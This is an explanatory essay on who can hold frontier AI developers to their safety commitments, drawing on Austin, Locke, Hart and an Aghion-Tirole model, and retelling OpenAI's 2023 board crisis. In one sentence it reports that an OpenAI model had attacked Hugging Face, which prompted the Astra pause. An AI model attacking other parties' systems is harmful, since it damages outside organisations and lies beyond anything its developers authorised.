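# Who can make frontier AI developers keep their safety commitments

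## Safety commitments and the parties that might enforce them

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks in many fields. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead the group, which also includes Meta and xAI. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (Mayer Brown, 2025). Some of its duties apply only to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

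These companies accept that their products could become dangerous, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon or break into critical computer systems. Since 2023 they have made a series of safety commitments about how they will test, secure, release or withhold their models. Whether anyone can hold a company to a commitment depends first on what kind of commitment it is.

### Four kinds of commitment

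The loosest kind of safety commitment is the voluntary pledge, a public promise with no legal penalty for breaking it. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, for example, leading AI companies promised governments that they would write safety frameworks and follow them. CSIS, a Washington think tank, compared nine schemes for governing frontier AI in *Toward a Federal Framework* and ranked the Seoul text as one of the two lightest.

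A developer's safety framework sets out which model capabilities will trigger which precautions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model as "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. OpenAI then commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A framework is voluntary unless a law makes it binding, but it is specific enough for an outsider to check.

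A contractual undertaking is a promise to a named party who can sue over it. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced arrangements with four outside evaluators (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce). According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the signed agreements give access to internal material such as source code, training data and saved versions of unfinished models. OpenAI linked the agreements to a voluntary pledge it had made under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, so the same promise can start as a pledge and become a contract. OpenAI's 2025 agreements with two state attorneys general are a more significant example.

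Finally, statutes impose some duties. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and Illinois also requires third-party evaluation. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a dangerous model down completely, but the governor vetoed it. CSIS found no such requirement in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. The advocacy group ARI argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no law yet requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk.

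The statutory duty therefore depends on text that the developer writes, and some developers keep that text separate from their voluntary commitments. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to address California and EU requirements, and kept its Preparedness Framework for internal practices, some of which go beyond the law. Anthropic did much the same with a Frontier Compliance Framework. Brittney Gallagher of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, objects to this arrangement in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describing Anthropic's legal document as much thinner than its voluntary one, with risk tiers but no binding precautions attached to them. If that is right, regulators cannot enforce the more detailed commitments.

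### What each party can order

Inside a company, the directors have the broadest power. The board appoints and dismisses the chief executive, and it can order the company to delay a model, fund a safety team or rewrite a framework. In practice, boards delegate most of this. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the chief executive or a delegate decides (with or without the group's participation), and the board may reverse the decision. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the framework, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to represent the company's public purpose. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that its expert reviewers could not establish which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any,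 can stop a release independently of the executives.

Shareholders own the company but have limited control over its decisions. They elect directors and vote on a few large matters, such as a merger or a change to the company's charter, but they ordinarily cannot order management to hold back a product. If directors breach their legal duties, shareholders can sue on the company's behalf, but judges give directors wide latitude over business decisions.

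Some companies are controlled by a nonprofit, which can appoint and remove the company's directors, much as a majority shareholder could, but must use that power for its charitable purpose. A charity regulator enforces this duty. In the United States the regulator is usually the state attorney general, who can demand records, sue the nonprofit's directors for misusing charitable assets, and ask a judge to remove them or block a transaction. Without a controlling nonprofit, the attorney general can use only the laws that apply to any business, such as consumer protection law.

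A statutory regulator has only the powers the legislature gave it. Depending on the act, it may be able to demand documents, impose fines or take a product off the market.

A court can order payment, disclosure, the unwinding of a deal or a halt to some activity. But a judge can act only once someone brings a case, and can remedy only a breach of law, not a broken promise that breaks no law.

A court can act only when someone with standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim, files a case. In a US federal court, plaintiffs must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that the court can remedy. State courts apply their own tests, which are often looser, and a statute may allow only a single official to enforce it. A customer who paid for a product because of a false safety claim may well have standing, but someone who only read the claim on a company blog and now worries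 about harm to the world probably does not.

The most important remedy for a model release is the injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. A company that disobeys is in contempt, and the judge can impose mounting fines or even jail the people responsible. A court can grant an injunction before any harm occurs, whereas damages come afterwards, often years later. A preliminary injunction applies while the case is still running. To get one, the plaintiff normally has to show that the claim is likely to succeed and that delay would cause harm money could not repair, which is hard when the risk has not yet materialised.

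Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people their conduct affects. Under Delaware law, which governs both companies, only shareholders can sue over how directors strike this balance; the other people affected cannot. The shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. The form therefore mainly protects directors who choose caution over profit, and does little to make other directors choose it.

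### Three roles that are easy to confuse

Ask who controls a company's safety decisions and you can get three honest answers, because the question has three meanings.

In a hypothetical children's football club, the committee has the legal right to set the rules, including whether coaches must pass a criminal-record check. The club declares on its website that it answers to the town's families. For years the families ask for checks and the committee delays. Then the club's insurer writes that it will not renew the policy without checks, and within a month every coach has a certificate.

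The committee has formal authority, which is the legal right to make or overturn the decision. The insurer is the effective enforcer because its threat changed what the club did, even though it has no vote and no right to set the club's rules. The threat worked because it carried a sanction, a penalty the insurer could impose. The families are the nominal principal, the group the club says it answers to. A nominal principal can't always act on that status, and here the families could not.

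One party can fill all three roles, as a sole owner who runs a shop does, but in frontier AI the roles tend to be split among different parties. OpenAI's stated mission is that advanced AI should benefit "all of humanity", but humanity has no board seat, shares or legal standing. A board may have formal authority but be unable to use it. A party with no formal say, such as a large customer or a key group of employees, may be able to do the company more harm than it will accept.

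### How the commitments have held up

Enforcement matters because developers have a poor recent record of keeping their safety promises. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own as their models approached danger thresholds, in some cases by making the pause depend on competitors. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. This is a reason to treat the institute's letter grades with some caution, but less of a reason to doubt the finding about pause pledges, because anyone can see the change in the companies' own documents.

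In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic called its framework "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped that language. The July 2026 version promises delay in only two situations. The first is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model of its own. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has contained catastrophic risk and its own precautions fall short of theirs. Anthropic also lists what the whole industry ought to do, but writes that it cannot commit to following the list unilaterally.

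OpenAI moved in a similar direction earlier. It had said it would release nothing above "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that, after an update in April 2025, OpenAI would release "high risk" models with suitable safeguards and would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released something similar. The actual clause is narrower. OpenAI may lower its required safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them, provided that this does not meaningfully increase overall risk, OpenAI says publicly what it is doing, and it remains more protective than the rival.

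Rewriting a promise is different from breaking one, and the difference matters for enforcement: a party who can punish only breaches has no hold on a company that amends the text first. There are alleged breaches too. Gallagher collects several:

- xAI's framework barred deployment of any model that lied more than half the time on a particular honesty test. A week after publishing it, the company released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI answered that the threshold did not apply to a model built for coding.
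- Google had committed to fresh risk evaluations for any update with meaningful new capabilities. In February 2026 it released an upgraded reasoning mode that scored 84.6% on a test where the standard model had managed 31.1%, and it pointed to the older model's evaluations. Asked again, it said that additional evaluations had confirmed the upgrade was safe.
- OpenAI faced a complaint that it had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its framework required, and replied that the wording was ambiguous.

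All three accounts come from one watchdog, and the companies dispute its reading in each. Each dispute is about the meaning of a sentence that the company itself wrote, and nobody outside the company had the authority to settle that meaning before the model was released.

The developers have a serious answer to the wider charge. They argue, roughly, that a company that stops alone falls behind less careful rivals, which leaves the world no safer and the careful company unable to do safety research at the frontier. In a TIME interview quoted by Semafor, an Anthropic executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced version 3.0: its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had moved slowly, and some of the strictest precautions, such as security against the most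 capable state hackers, may be impossible for one company to achieve.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, of the research group GovAI, came to agree with much of this after a negative first reaction. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they note that Anthropic lowered none of its existing precautions and that a footnote in the old policy already contained an escape clause for when rivals did less. The old rule also gave the company a reason not to notice that a model had crossed a line, since noticing could mean a very costly pause. They think it better to admit such constraints than to keep a promise the company would not honour. They worry most that the old promise had made a reckless release more damaging to Anthropic's reputation, and that other developers will now cut their own commitments without adding the new risk reports that Anthropic offers in exchange.

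The collective-action argument looks sound as far as it goes, but it is also an admission that the pause pledge depended entirely on the company's own willingness to accept the consequences of pausing. Anthropic more or less accepts this, since its July 2026 policy describes third-party governance of all relevant developers as probably the best way to put its industry-wide recommendations into practice.

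At least one developer has stopped when its framework required it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of Astra, a model in development, because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* adds that the company suspended internal work on Astra until it could meet stricter security controls, and held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

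The pause came soon after an OpenAI model had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share AI models, and OpenAI announced that same month that it was rewriting the framework. OpenAI may have stopped the work because of the framework, or because of how governments and customers would respond to a second attack. Its statements do not settle which, so the pause is not a clear case of self-restraint.

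## Austin and Locke on who holds power and who is obeyed

Philosophers and lawyers have long separated the right to rule from the power to rule, mostly in arguments about kings and parliaments. John Locke argued in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that rulers hold their power in trust for the people and forfeit it if they betray that trust. In *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* (1832), John Austin set out to identify a country's sovereign by looking at whom people obey, without asking who deserved to be sovereign.

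### Commands and sanctions

According to Austin, you command me if you express a wish that I do something, or refrain from it, and you are able and willing to harm me if I ignore you. A command can be worded politely. Austin quotes Tacitus on soldiers who put their demand to a commander as a prayer nobody could refuse. But even the sternest order is only a wish if the speaker cannot or will not punish disobedience. Austin calls the threatened harm the sanction, and says anyone exposed to it is under a duty to obey.

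For Austin, even the smallest chance of the smallest harm is enough to turn a wish into a command, although a larger or likelier harm makes obedience more probable. He did not count rewards as sanctions. Locke and Jeremy Bentham had both done so, which Austin thought confusing, since someone who offers to pay you for a service is not ordering you to perform it. By this test, a government department that offers an AI company a new contract in return for safety testing is offering an inducement, but if it threatens to cancel a contract the company already depends on, it is issuing a command.

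Austin calls someone a "superior" if they can force others to comply by threatening harm, and only to the extent that they can. Two parties are therefore often each other's superiors. A king can punish any of his subjects, but he also fears provoking all of them at once. A member of parliament helps make the law that binds a judge, and the judge can sentence that member for breaking it.

Austin also describes rules that look like law but have no sanction behind them. One is what Roman jurists called an "imperfect law", a statute that declares an act a crime but attaches no punishment. Austin regards such a statute as advice. The voluntary pledges AI developers made at the Seoul summit fit this description well, at least in that they carry no legal penalties.

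The other kind is a rule that a sovereign makes for itself. The Roman people once solemnly resolved never to pass a law punishing a particular individual, and put the resolution into their legal code, worded as a command. Austin says that it bound nobody, because the people could repeal it whenever they liked and no one above them could punish a breach. In his view it was only a maxim they had adopted as a guide.

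A developer's safety framework is in much the same position when the company writes it, interprets it and can amend it. A statute like California's adds an external penalty, but the company still decides what the framework says.

### What makes a sovereign

For Austin, a sovereign is a person or body that most members of a society habitually obey and that does not habitually obey any other human being or body. A viceroy meets only the first condition, because the province obeys him but he obeys the king who sent him.

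Austin counts a person or body as sovereign only if people obey it habitually. When allied armies occupied France in 1815, the French government did what the allied monarchs told it to do, but Austin denies that this made them sovereign over France, because their commands were few and the obedience soon ended. He also denies that the great powers were sovereign over Saxony, a weak state that gave way whenever they insisted. He admits that nobody can say exactly how much obedience makes a habit. For example, he thinks it impossible to name the moment after the war between Charles I and Parliament when Parliament became the sovereign of a reunited England.

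A customer or an investor who once forces a company to change course is therefore in the position of the allies in 1815. The customer or investor was an effective enforcer on that occasion, but the company will not necessarily obey them next time.

Austin adds that a sovereign must be a "determinate" body, one whose members could in principle all be identified. A business partnership of three named people is determinate. So is Parliament, because fixed descriptions such as "elected representative of the commons" pick out every member. The people who share a general opinion form an indeterminate body, because nobody can say exactly who or how many they are. Such a body cannot meet, issue an order or appoint an agent. Its disapproval may still hurt, but the harm comes from the individuals who act on it, and no one can say beforehand who they will be.

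Austin illustrates this with the etiquette of barristers, whose general opinion condemned currying favour with the attorneys who gave them work. The barristers who held that opinion were an indeterminate group. If some of them had met and passed a resolution against the practice, they would have become a determinate body and could have issued a command.

Near the end of his last lecture, Austin discusses the old division of governments into *de jure* (rightful) and *de facto* (actual). A government may be both, or it may hold power but be thought wrongful, or be thought rightful after another has displaced it. Austin says a displaced government is, strictly, no longer a government, though its supporters think it ought to be one again. He also holds that a country's own law cannot make its sovereign lawful or unlawful, since that law exists only because the sovereign enforces it. People can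 still judge a government by public opinion or by the law of God, which for Austin means the general happiness.

Austin's treatment of the House of Commons is closest to the problem of a company with a public mission. He first describes the electors as handing over their power absolutely for the life of a parliament, so that its members could even vote to extend their own term from seven years to twenty. He then corrects himself, writing that, speaking accurately, the members are "merely trustees for the body by which they are elected and appointed", and the electors keep their share of sovereignty throughout. But the trust is tacit and vague, and only the members' fear of offending the community enforces it.

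Austin thinks the law could securely enforce representatives' duties to their electors, but only if the electors took a direct part in making that law, so that no one could undo it without their consent. If Parliament alone passed a statute defining those duties, it could repeal the statute without asking the electors. He points to New York, where the citizens had established the state constitution directly and the courts would refuse to apply any ordinary statute that conflicted with it. Similarly, a company's commitment is weaker if the board can cancel it alone than if the board needs the agreement of someone outside the company.

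### Locke on power held in trust

Locke thought that while a government stands, the legislature is supreme, because whoever can make laws for others must be above them. But it has "only a fiduciary power to act for certain ends", meaning power held for someone else's benefit, as a guardian holds power for a child's. If the legislature neglects or works against those ends, it forfeits its power, which returns to the people who granted it. The people therefore also have a supreme power to remove or alter the legislature, but Locke writes in chapter XIII that this power can never operate until the government is dissolved.

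Locke gives the example of English towns that had decayed until hardly a sheepfold was left, yet still sent as many representatives to Parliament as whole counties did. Everyone could see that this was absurd, but most people thought nothing could be done, because the people have "no power to act as long as the government stands". Locke suggested that the executive, which summoned the legislature, might correct the proportions of representation.

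Locke says the executive, the person who carries out the laws, may also be called supreme, but only "in a very tolerable sense". He means a single ruler who heads the administration and whose consent every new law requires. Since such a ruler must agree to any law that would restrain him, he is no more subordinate than he chooses to be. If the executive has no share in making laws, the legislature can replace him at will. Even a ruler who does have a share can demand obedience only as an officer of the law. When he acts on his private will, he becomes a private person whom nobody has to obey.

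The final chapter of the *Second Treatise of Government* describes when power returns to the people. This can happen when the ruler damages the legislature by putting his own will in place of the laws, stopping the legislature from meeting or debating freely, changing how its members are elected without the people's consent, or delivering the country to a foreign power. A ruler who stops executing the laws also dissolves the government. Power also returns to the people when the legislature or the ruler breaches their trust by using power against the people it was meant to protect. If the people appointed a legislature only for a limited time, power returns to them when that time runs out.

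Locke argued that the people decide whether a trustee has broken the trust, because anyone who appoints a deputy must be able to judge the deputy's conduct and dismiss him. He did not think this would lead to constant rebellions, since people put up with bad laws and great mistakes and rebel only when "a long train of abuses" has made the rulers' purpose clear.

Locke says that telling people they may set up a new legislature once they are already enslaved is "rather mockery than relief", so he gives them a right to prevent tyranny as well as to escape it. This is in tension with his earlier statement that they can do nothing until the government is dissolved. He seems to reconcile the two by treating the betrayal itself as dissolving the government, so the people need not wait for all of the damage, though they still have to see the betrayal coming.

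### How far a company resembles a state

Neither writer was describing an AI company, but some of Austin's terms, such as "command", apply to one literally. When a club votes for a rule and expels members who break it, Austin counts the rule as a command even though it is not law. Boards, customers and insurers can issue commands in the same sense. Austin's "sovereign" and Locke's "people" apply to an AI company only by analogy.

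In a company, the board is roughly the legislature and the chief executive is the executive. A chief executive who controls enough votes to block any board decision resembles Locke's ruler, who is subordinate only as far as he chooses to be. A hired chief executive without those votes is formally subordinate to the board. Like Locke's legislature, the board meets from time to time, while the executives work every day.

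Shareholders, or a controlling nonprofit, most resemble the people who appoint the legislature. They are better off than Locke's people in that they can replace directors while the company carries on as before. Locke's gloomier picture better fits anyone without a vote, since the board may owe them something but they have no way to enforce it.

That is the position of humanity, which OpenAI's mission names as the beneficiary of its work. Humanity may count as a determinate body in Austin's sense, because he counts a whole class as determinate if a clear description fixes its membership, and "every living human being" is a fairly clear description. If the mission also covers people not yet born, the membership becomes uncertain.

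The stronger argument is that eight billion people will not agree unanimously on a model release, so anyone who speaks of humanity's wishes must mean the opinion of some large part of it. That part is an unknown portion of a larger group, which is Austin's main case of an indeterminate body. Such a body cannot hold a meeting, appoint a lawyer or threaten a boycott. Austin thought any determinate body could do these things, but humanity lacks the procedures for them even if its membership is clear. Particular people can organise, as the barristers could have done. A campaign group or a government is then a determinate body that can issue commands, but it does so on its own authority and not on humanity's.

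Locke's argument raises a different problem. He holds that the people may judge their rulers because they appointed them. The people are both the trustor, who hands over power, and the beneficiary, who is meant to gain by it. OpenAI's founders created the organisation and named humanity as the beneficiary, but humanity appointed nobody there, so the trustor Locke's argument depends on is missing. One can still make a good argument that people who bear a serious risk deserve a say in it, but that argument rests on the risk and not on any grant of power.

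A more basic difference is that a company is never sovereign. A state allows it to exist, interprets its charter in court, and can fine or dissolve it. In Austin's scheme the board is at most a subordinate authority, like a viceroy. He says in passing that courts examine whether a subordinate corporation had the legal power to make a by-law. No court could review his sovereign's laws in that way.

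This helps anyone trying to hold a company to its word. In Locke's account, when a ruler will not accept the people's judgment in a dispute, no judge on earth is left and they can appeal "only to heaven", by which he means force. But a dispute about a company can go to court. Austin's distinction between rightful and actual government also regains some practical use, because a judge can declare that the people running a company are not its lawful directors and reinstate the lawful ones.

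People who look only inside the company for the final authority will overlook the state. But the state's authority is limited too. Austin notes that a lawmaker with no power over someone only expresses a wish when it tells that person what to do, so a foreign government's power over a developer depends largely on what the developer owns or sells in that country.

### Hart's objection: obedience is not authority

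H. L. A. Hart, in *Sovereign and Subject*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), found a flaw in Austin's account that affects companies as much as kingdoms. In his example, a king, Rex I, dies after his people have obeyed him for many years, and his son Rex II issues his first order. Nobody has had time to form a habit of obeying Rex II, so on Austin's definition he is not sovereign, his order is not law, and the country must wait to see whether a habit develops. Most countries avoid this gap through an accepted rule of succession. In Hart's example, people already accept that the eldest son succeeds, so Rex II has the right to make law as soon as his father dies.

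Hart concludes that habits and threats cannot explain a right to rule, and that explaining it requires rules that people accept. If a group merely has a habit of going to the cinema on Saturdays, nobody is at fault for staying at home. A rule exists when people treat the usual behaviour as a standard, criticise those who depart from it and regard the criticism as fair. Hart calls this the internal aspect of rules. Chess players, for example, all move the queen in the same way and also think that anyone who moves it differently has made a mistake.

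Defenders of Austin answer that people have a habit of obeying the office, whoever holds it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Austin*, some commentators think he meant this all along, and parts of his lectures support them. Austin explains the maxim "the king never dies" by saying that the crown passes at once to whoever fits the legal description of the heir. He also blames the instability of the Roman Empire on its lack of a settled way to choose emperors.

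A teaching note from Pomona College gives what is probably Hart's best reply. Suppose Rex II has a brother, Bruce, who also claims the throne. People cannot work out which brother to obey from a habit of obeying "the king". They need a rule to determine who the king is, whereas Austin relied on habit to determine this.

 

Company law supports Hart's view. A new chief executive can give valid instructions on the first morning, before anyone has a habit of following them. If two people claim the post, employees and banks look to the charter and the board's resolutions to decide who holds it. Formal authority therefore comes from rules, and counting who obeys whom will not show who has it. Austin's account of commands and sanctions still explains effective enforcement, because enforcement like that of the football club's insurer does not depend on a right.

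Hart also gives a more hopeful view of a company's promises to itself. He sees no reason why a lawmaker should not be bound by its own word once people accept that word as a standard. A safety framework could bind a company in this way if its engineers and managers treated a breach as a fault and said so. Whether they do has to be established for each company, and they may stop when the standard becomes expensive to keep.

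### Formal and real authority

Rules may give a board the final decision but leave it with little influence, because it has to rely on what the executives tell it. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) model this problem in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They contrast formal authority with real authority, by which they mean effective control over decisions. Real authority in this sense differs from effective enforcement, because an executive can get his way without threatening anyone if the board knows too little.

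The model has a principal, such as a board, and an agent, such as a chief executive. They can carry out one project or none, and at first all the projects look alike. The principal's favourite project would bring her a profit of B, and the agent's would bring him a private benefit of b, perhaps a better career or easier work. If the agent's favourite goes ahead, the principal expects αB, and if hers goes ahead, the agent expects βb. The numbers α and β lie between 0 and 1 and measure how closely their interests agree.

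Each party can spend effort on finding out what the projects are worth. The principal succeeds with probability E, at a cost of gₚ(E), and the agent succeeds with probability e, at a cost of gₐ(e). When the principal has formal authority, their expected payoffs are:

uₚ = EB + (1 − E)eαB − gₚ(E)

uₐ = Eβb + (1 − E)eb − gₐ(e)

The first term in each line covers the cases where the principal is informed and picks her own favourite. The second covers those where only the agent is informed. He proposes his favourite, and she approves it because on average it is better for her than doing nothing. If neither is informed, nothing happens and both receive zero.

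Suppose the charter gives the principal every decision, but she is informed with probability 0.3 and the agent with probability 0.8. She makes the decision herself in 30% of cases. She approves the agent's choice in 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%, and nothing changes in the remaining 0.7 × 0.2 = 14%.

If the principal hands formal authority to the agent, he chooses whenever he is informed, and follows her suggestion when only she is. The payoffs become:

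uₚ = eαB + (1 − e)EB − gₚ(E)

uₐ = eb + (1 − e)Eβb − gₐ(e)

With the same probabilities, the results compare as follows.

| Whose favourite goes ahead | Principal has formal authority | Agent has formal authority |
|---|---|---|
| The principal's | 30% | 6% |
| The agent's | 56% | 80% |
| Neither | 14% | 14% |

Formal authority makes a difference only when both parties are informed, which happens in 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% of cases. If α is 0.5, the principal's expected profit before the cost of effort is 0.58B with formal authority and 0.46B without it. The right to decide is therefore worth 0.12B to her, much less than it appears to be.

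The comparison holds effort fixed, but in the full model both parties adjust their effort. A principal investigates more when she has more at stake and when she trusts the agent less. An agent who expects to be overruled puts in less work. Aghion and Tirole therefore think a principal may sensibly give up some control, because although some decisions will go against her, her agent will be better informed.

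Aghion and Tirole's principal approves the agent's proposal because they assume that even a project chosen to suit the agent is, on average, no worse for her than no project. That assumption may fail for dangerous AI, since a bad release could be far worse than no release. Suppose a good release is worth B, a bad one does harm worth 9B, and an uninformed board can only estimate the chance that the proposal is good. It should then approve only if that chance is above 90%. Aghion and Tirole add in a footnote that if some project would cause the principal a loss, and the agent can supply evidence that she can check, she can refuse to approve anything until he has shown that his proposal is not that project. So even an uninformed board has some power if a release needs its approval and it is prepared to refuse.

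Many boards have the weaker right to reverse a decision after the executives have made it. Aghion and Tirole call this contingent delegation. Reversing a decision does some harm itself, so a board steps in only when letting the mistake stand would do it more harm. Withdrawing a model that customers already use is expensive. If a company has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, it cannot recall the copies, so a right of reversal is worth nothing after release.

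Urgency shifts real authority towards the agent. In one version of the model, a product earns money only until a better one replaces it, and each day the principal spends investigating is a day of profit lost. The shorter the product's life, the sooner the principal stops checking and approves. Competition plausibly has this effect on AI developers' boards, since a rival's next model may be only weeks away.

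An agent may also have reason to keep the principal ignorant. When she has formal authority, he gains from helping her investigate only if β is greater than e. In the example e is 0.8, so an executive would volunteer information only if he expected to keep more than 80% of his benefit when the board chose for itself. A body such as OpenAI's safety committee therefore needs a way to learn about a model without relying on the executives' goodwill.

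Adding overseers does not always help. If several principals share the same aim and split the profit, each may leave investigating to the others. If their aims differ, one may veto what another would have allowed, or the agent may play them off against each other.

### Five questions for each case

Austin, Locke, Hart and the two economists together suggest five questions to ask when a party is supposed to hold a developer to a safety commitment.

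1. Who may decide? The answer lies in a charter, contract or statute, and one should also check who can rewrite that document. If the company can do so alone, the commitment is close to Austin's maxim.

2. Who has the information? A party that learns about a model only from the executives will probably approve what they propose, unless it can demand evidence and is willing to refuse without it.

3. Who may invoke a sanction? It has to be a party that can act, such as an official with power to sue or a customer with a contract to cancel. "Humanity" and "the public" are not answers, although an organisation of particular people may be.

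4. Does the sanction outweigh the gain from breach? Austin observed that both the size of a penalty and its likelihood affect obedience, and multiplying them gives a rough test. A 20% chance of a $10 million fine has an expected cost of $2 million. If releasing a model early is worth $50 million, the fine would have to exceed $250 million to deter a company that cared only about money. An injunction works differently, because it can take away the gain itself.

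5. Has it ever changed conduct? Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often a superior overrules a subordinate, with a correction for proposals that the subordinate never made because he expected to lose. A regulator that has never brought a case may be powerless, or companies may already be avoiding whatever would provoke one. To tell these apart one needs evidence of what the company planned before the threat, what it did afterwards and what else might explain the change.

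## The OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023, and the power of staff

In November 2023 the directors of OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and five days later they agreed to take him back. They had a clear legal right to remove him, but they reversed their decision because almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, which had no vote on the board.

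The directors explained very little at the time. Several said more under oath in the spring of 2026, in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit about OpenAI's charitable mission. Altman denied being dishonest. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that Musk lost because he had sued too late, so the jury never had to decide whom to believe.

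### Five days in November

At the time, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's for-profit company, and the nonprofit's directors governed both. The company's investors did not elect them. The board had six members: Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The outsiders held no shares in OpenAI, and together with Sutskever they made a majority of four.

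David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury that a nonprofit's board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing its mission, according to Piedmont Exedra. Musk's lawyers were paying him for his opinion, but this part of his testimony is uncontroversial.

On Friday 17 November the four directors announced that they had dismissed Altman. According to OpenAI (2023), they did so because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made it harder for them to do their job. They gave no example and mentioned no safety incident, though they did refer to OpenAI's mission to benefit humanity. They appointed Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman as chairman, but expected him to stay as an employee.

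He quit the same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported that three more people had left, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki. Microsoft was calmer at first, and O'Brien (2023) quoted a company statement that it remained committed to Murati and her team.

Murati used her two days in charge to press for Altman's return. On Sunday the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Shear then threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Overnight Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered Altman and Brockman jobs running a new unit there, with places for colleagues who wanted to follow them.

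On Monday the staff sent the directors a letter demanding that they reinstate Altman and Brockman and then resign. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed it, including Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier. They wrote that they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which had assured them that it had jobs for everyone.

Many of the signatories also had money at stake. OpenAI had been arranging for employees to sell some of their shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. The sale would not have gone ahead if OpenAI had collapsed.

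The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday. Altman and Brockman came back, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed on it, joined by two new directors, the software executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers. Altman did not regain his board seat until March 2024. Microsoft gained a non-voting board observer, as Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted.

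### What the witnesses added in 2026

Toner testified by video that the dismissal had no single cause. She said the directors had seen a pattern in Altman's behaviour concerning his honesty and his resistance to their oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Early speculation had often centred on a single secret event, perhaps a dangerous discovery.

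Sutskever had started the effort to dismiss Altman. He testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence, and he wrote a 52-page document, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). In the document, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Murati had similar complaints. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her as saying that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite.

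McCauley told the court that the nonprofit structure was supposed to resist pressure from investors, but that it depended on executives keeping the board informed. She said the directors had come to doubt what Altman told them. This is Aghion and Tirole's problem of the uninformed principal. The OpenAI board overcame it for a while because senior staff went to the directors without Altman's knowledge.

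Safety came into the testimony less directly. Musk's lawyer alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Asked to assume that this was true, Schizer said no board could accept it, even if the model turned out to be harmless. The jury made no finding on the allegation. The dismissal was therefore an attempt to restore the board's ability to oversee the company, which it needed to enforce any safety commitment, rather than a penalty for one proven breach.

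The witnesses also made the staff letter look less like a vote of confidence in Altman, because their reasons for supporting his return did not depend on the directors being wrong about him. According to Calcalist, Sutskever said he had backed the reinstatement because otherwise "the company would be destroyed". Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, signed because she expected her colleagues to end up at Microsoft if Altman stayed away, and she thought Microsoft would care even less about safety, according to a trial report carried by Sarkari Forms.

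### Why the right to dismiss was not enough

A frontier developer needs researchers, computing power and a lot of money, and the directors' authority did not guarantee any of them. Employees were free to resign, and California law makes most agreements not to join a competitor unenforceable. Microsoft supplied much of the computing power and had put $13 billion into the for-profit company since 2019. When Sutskever was asked in court whether OpenAI could have made its technology powerful without substantial capital, he compared the difference to that between an ant and a cat.

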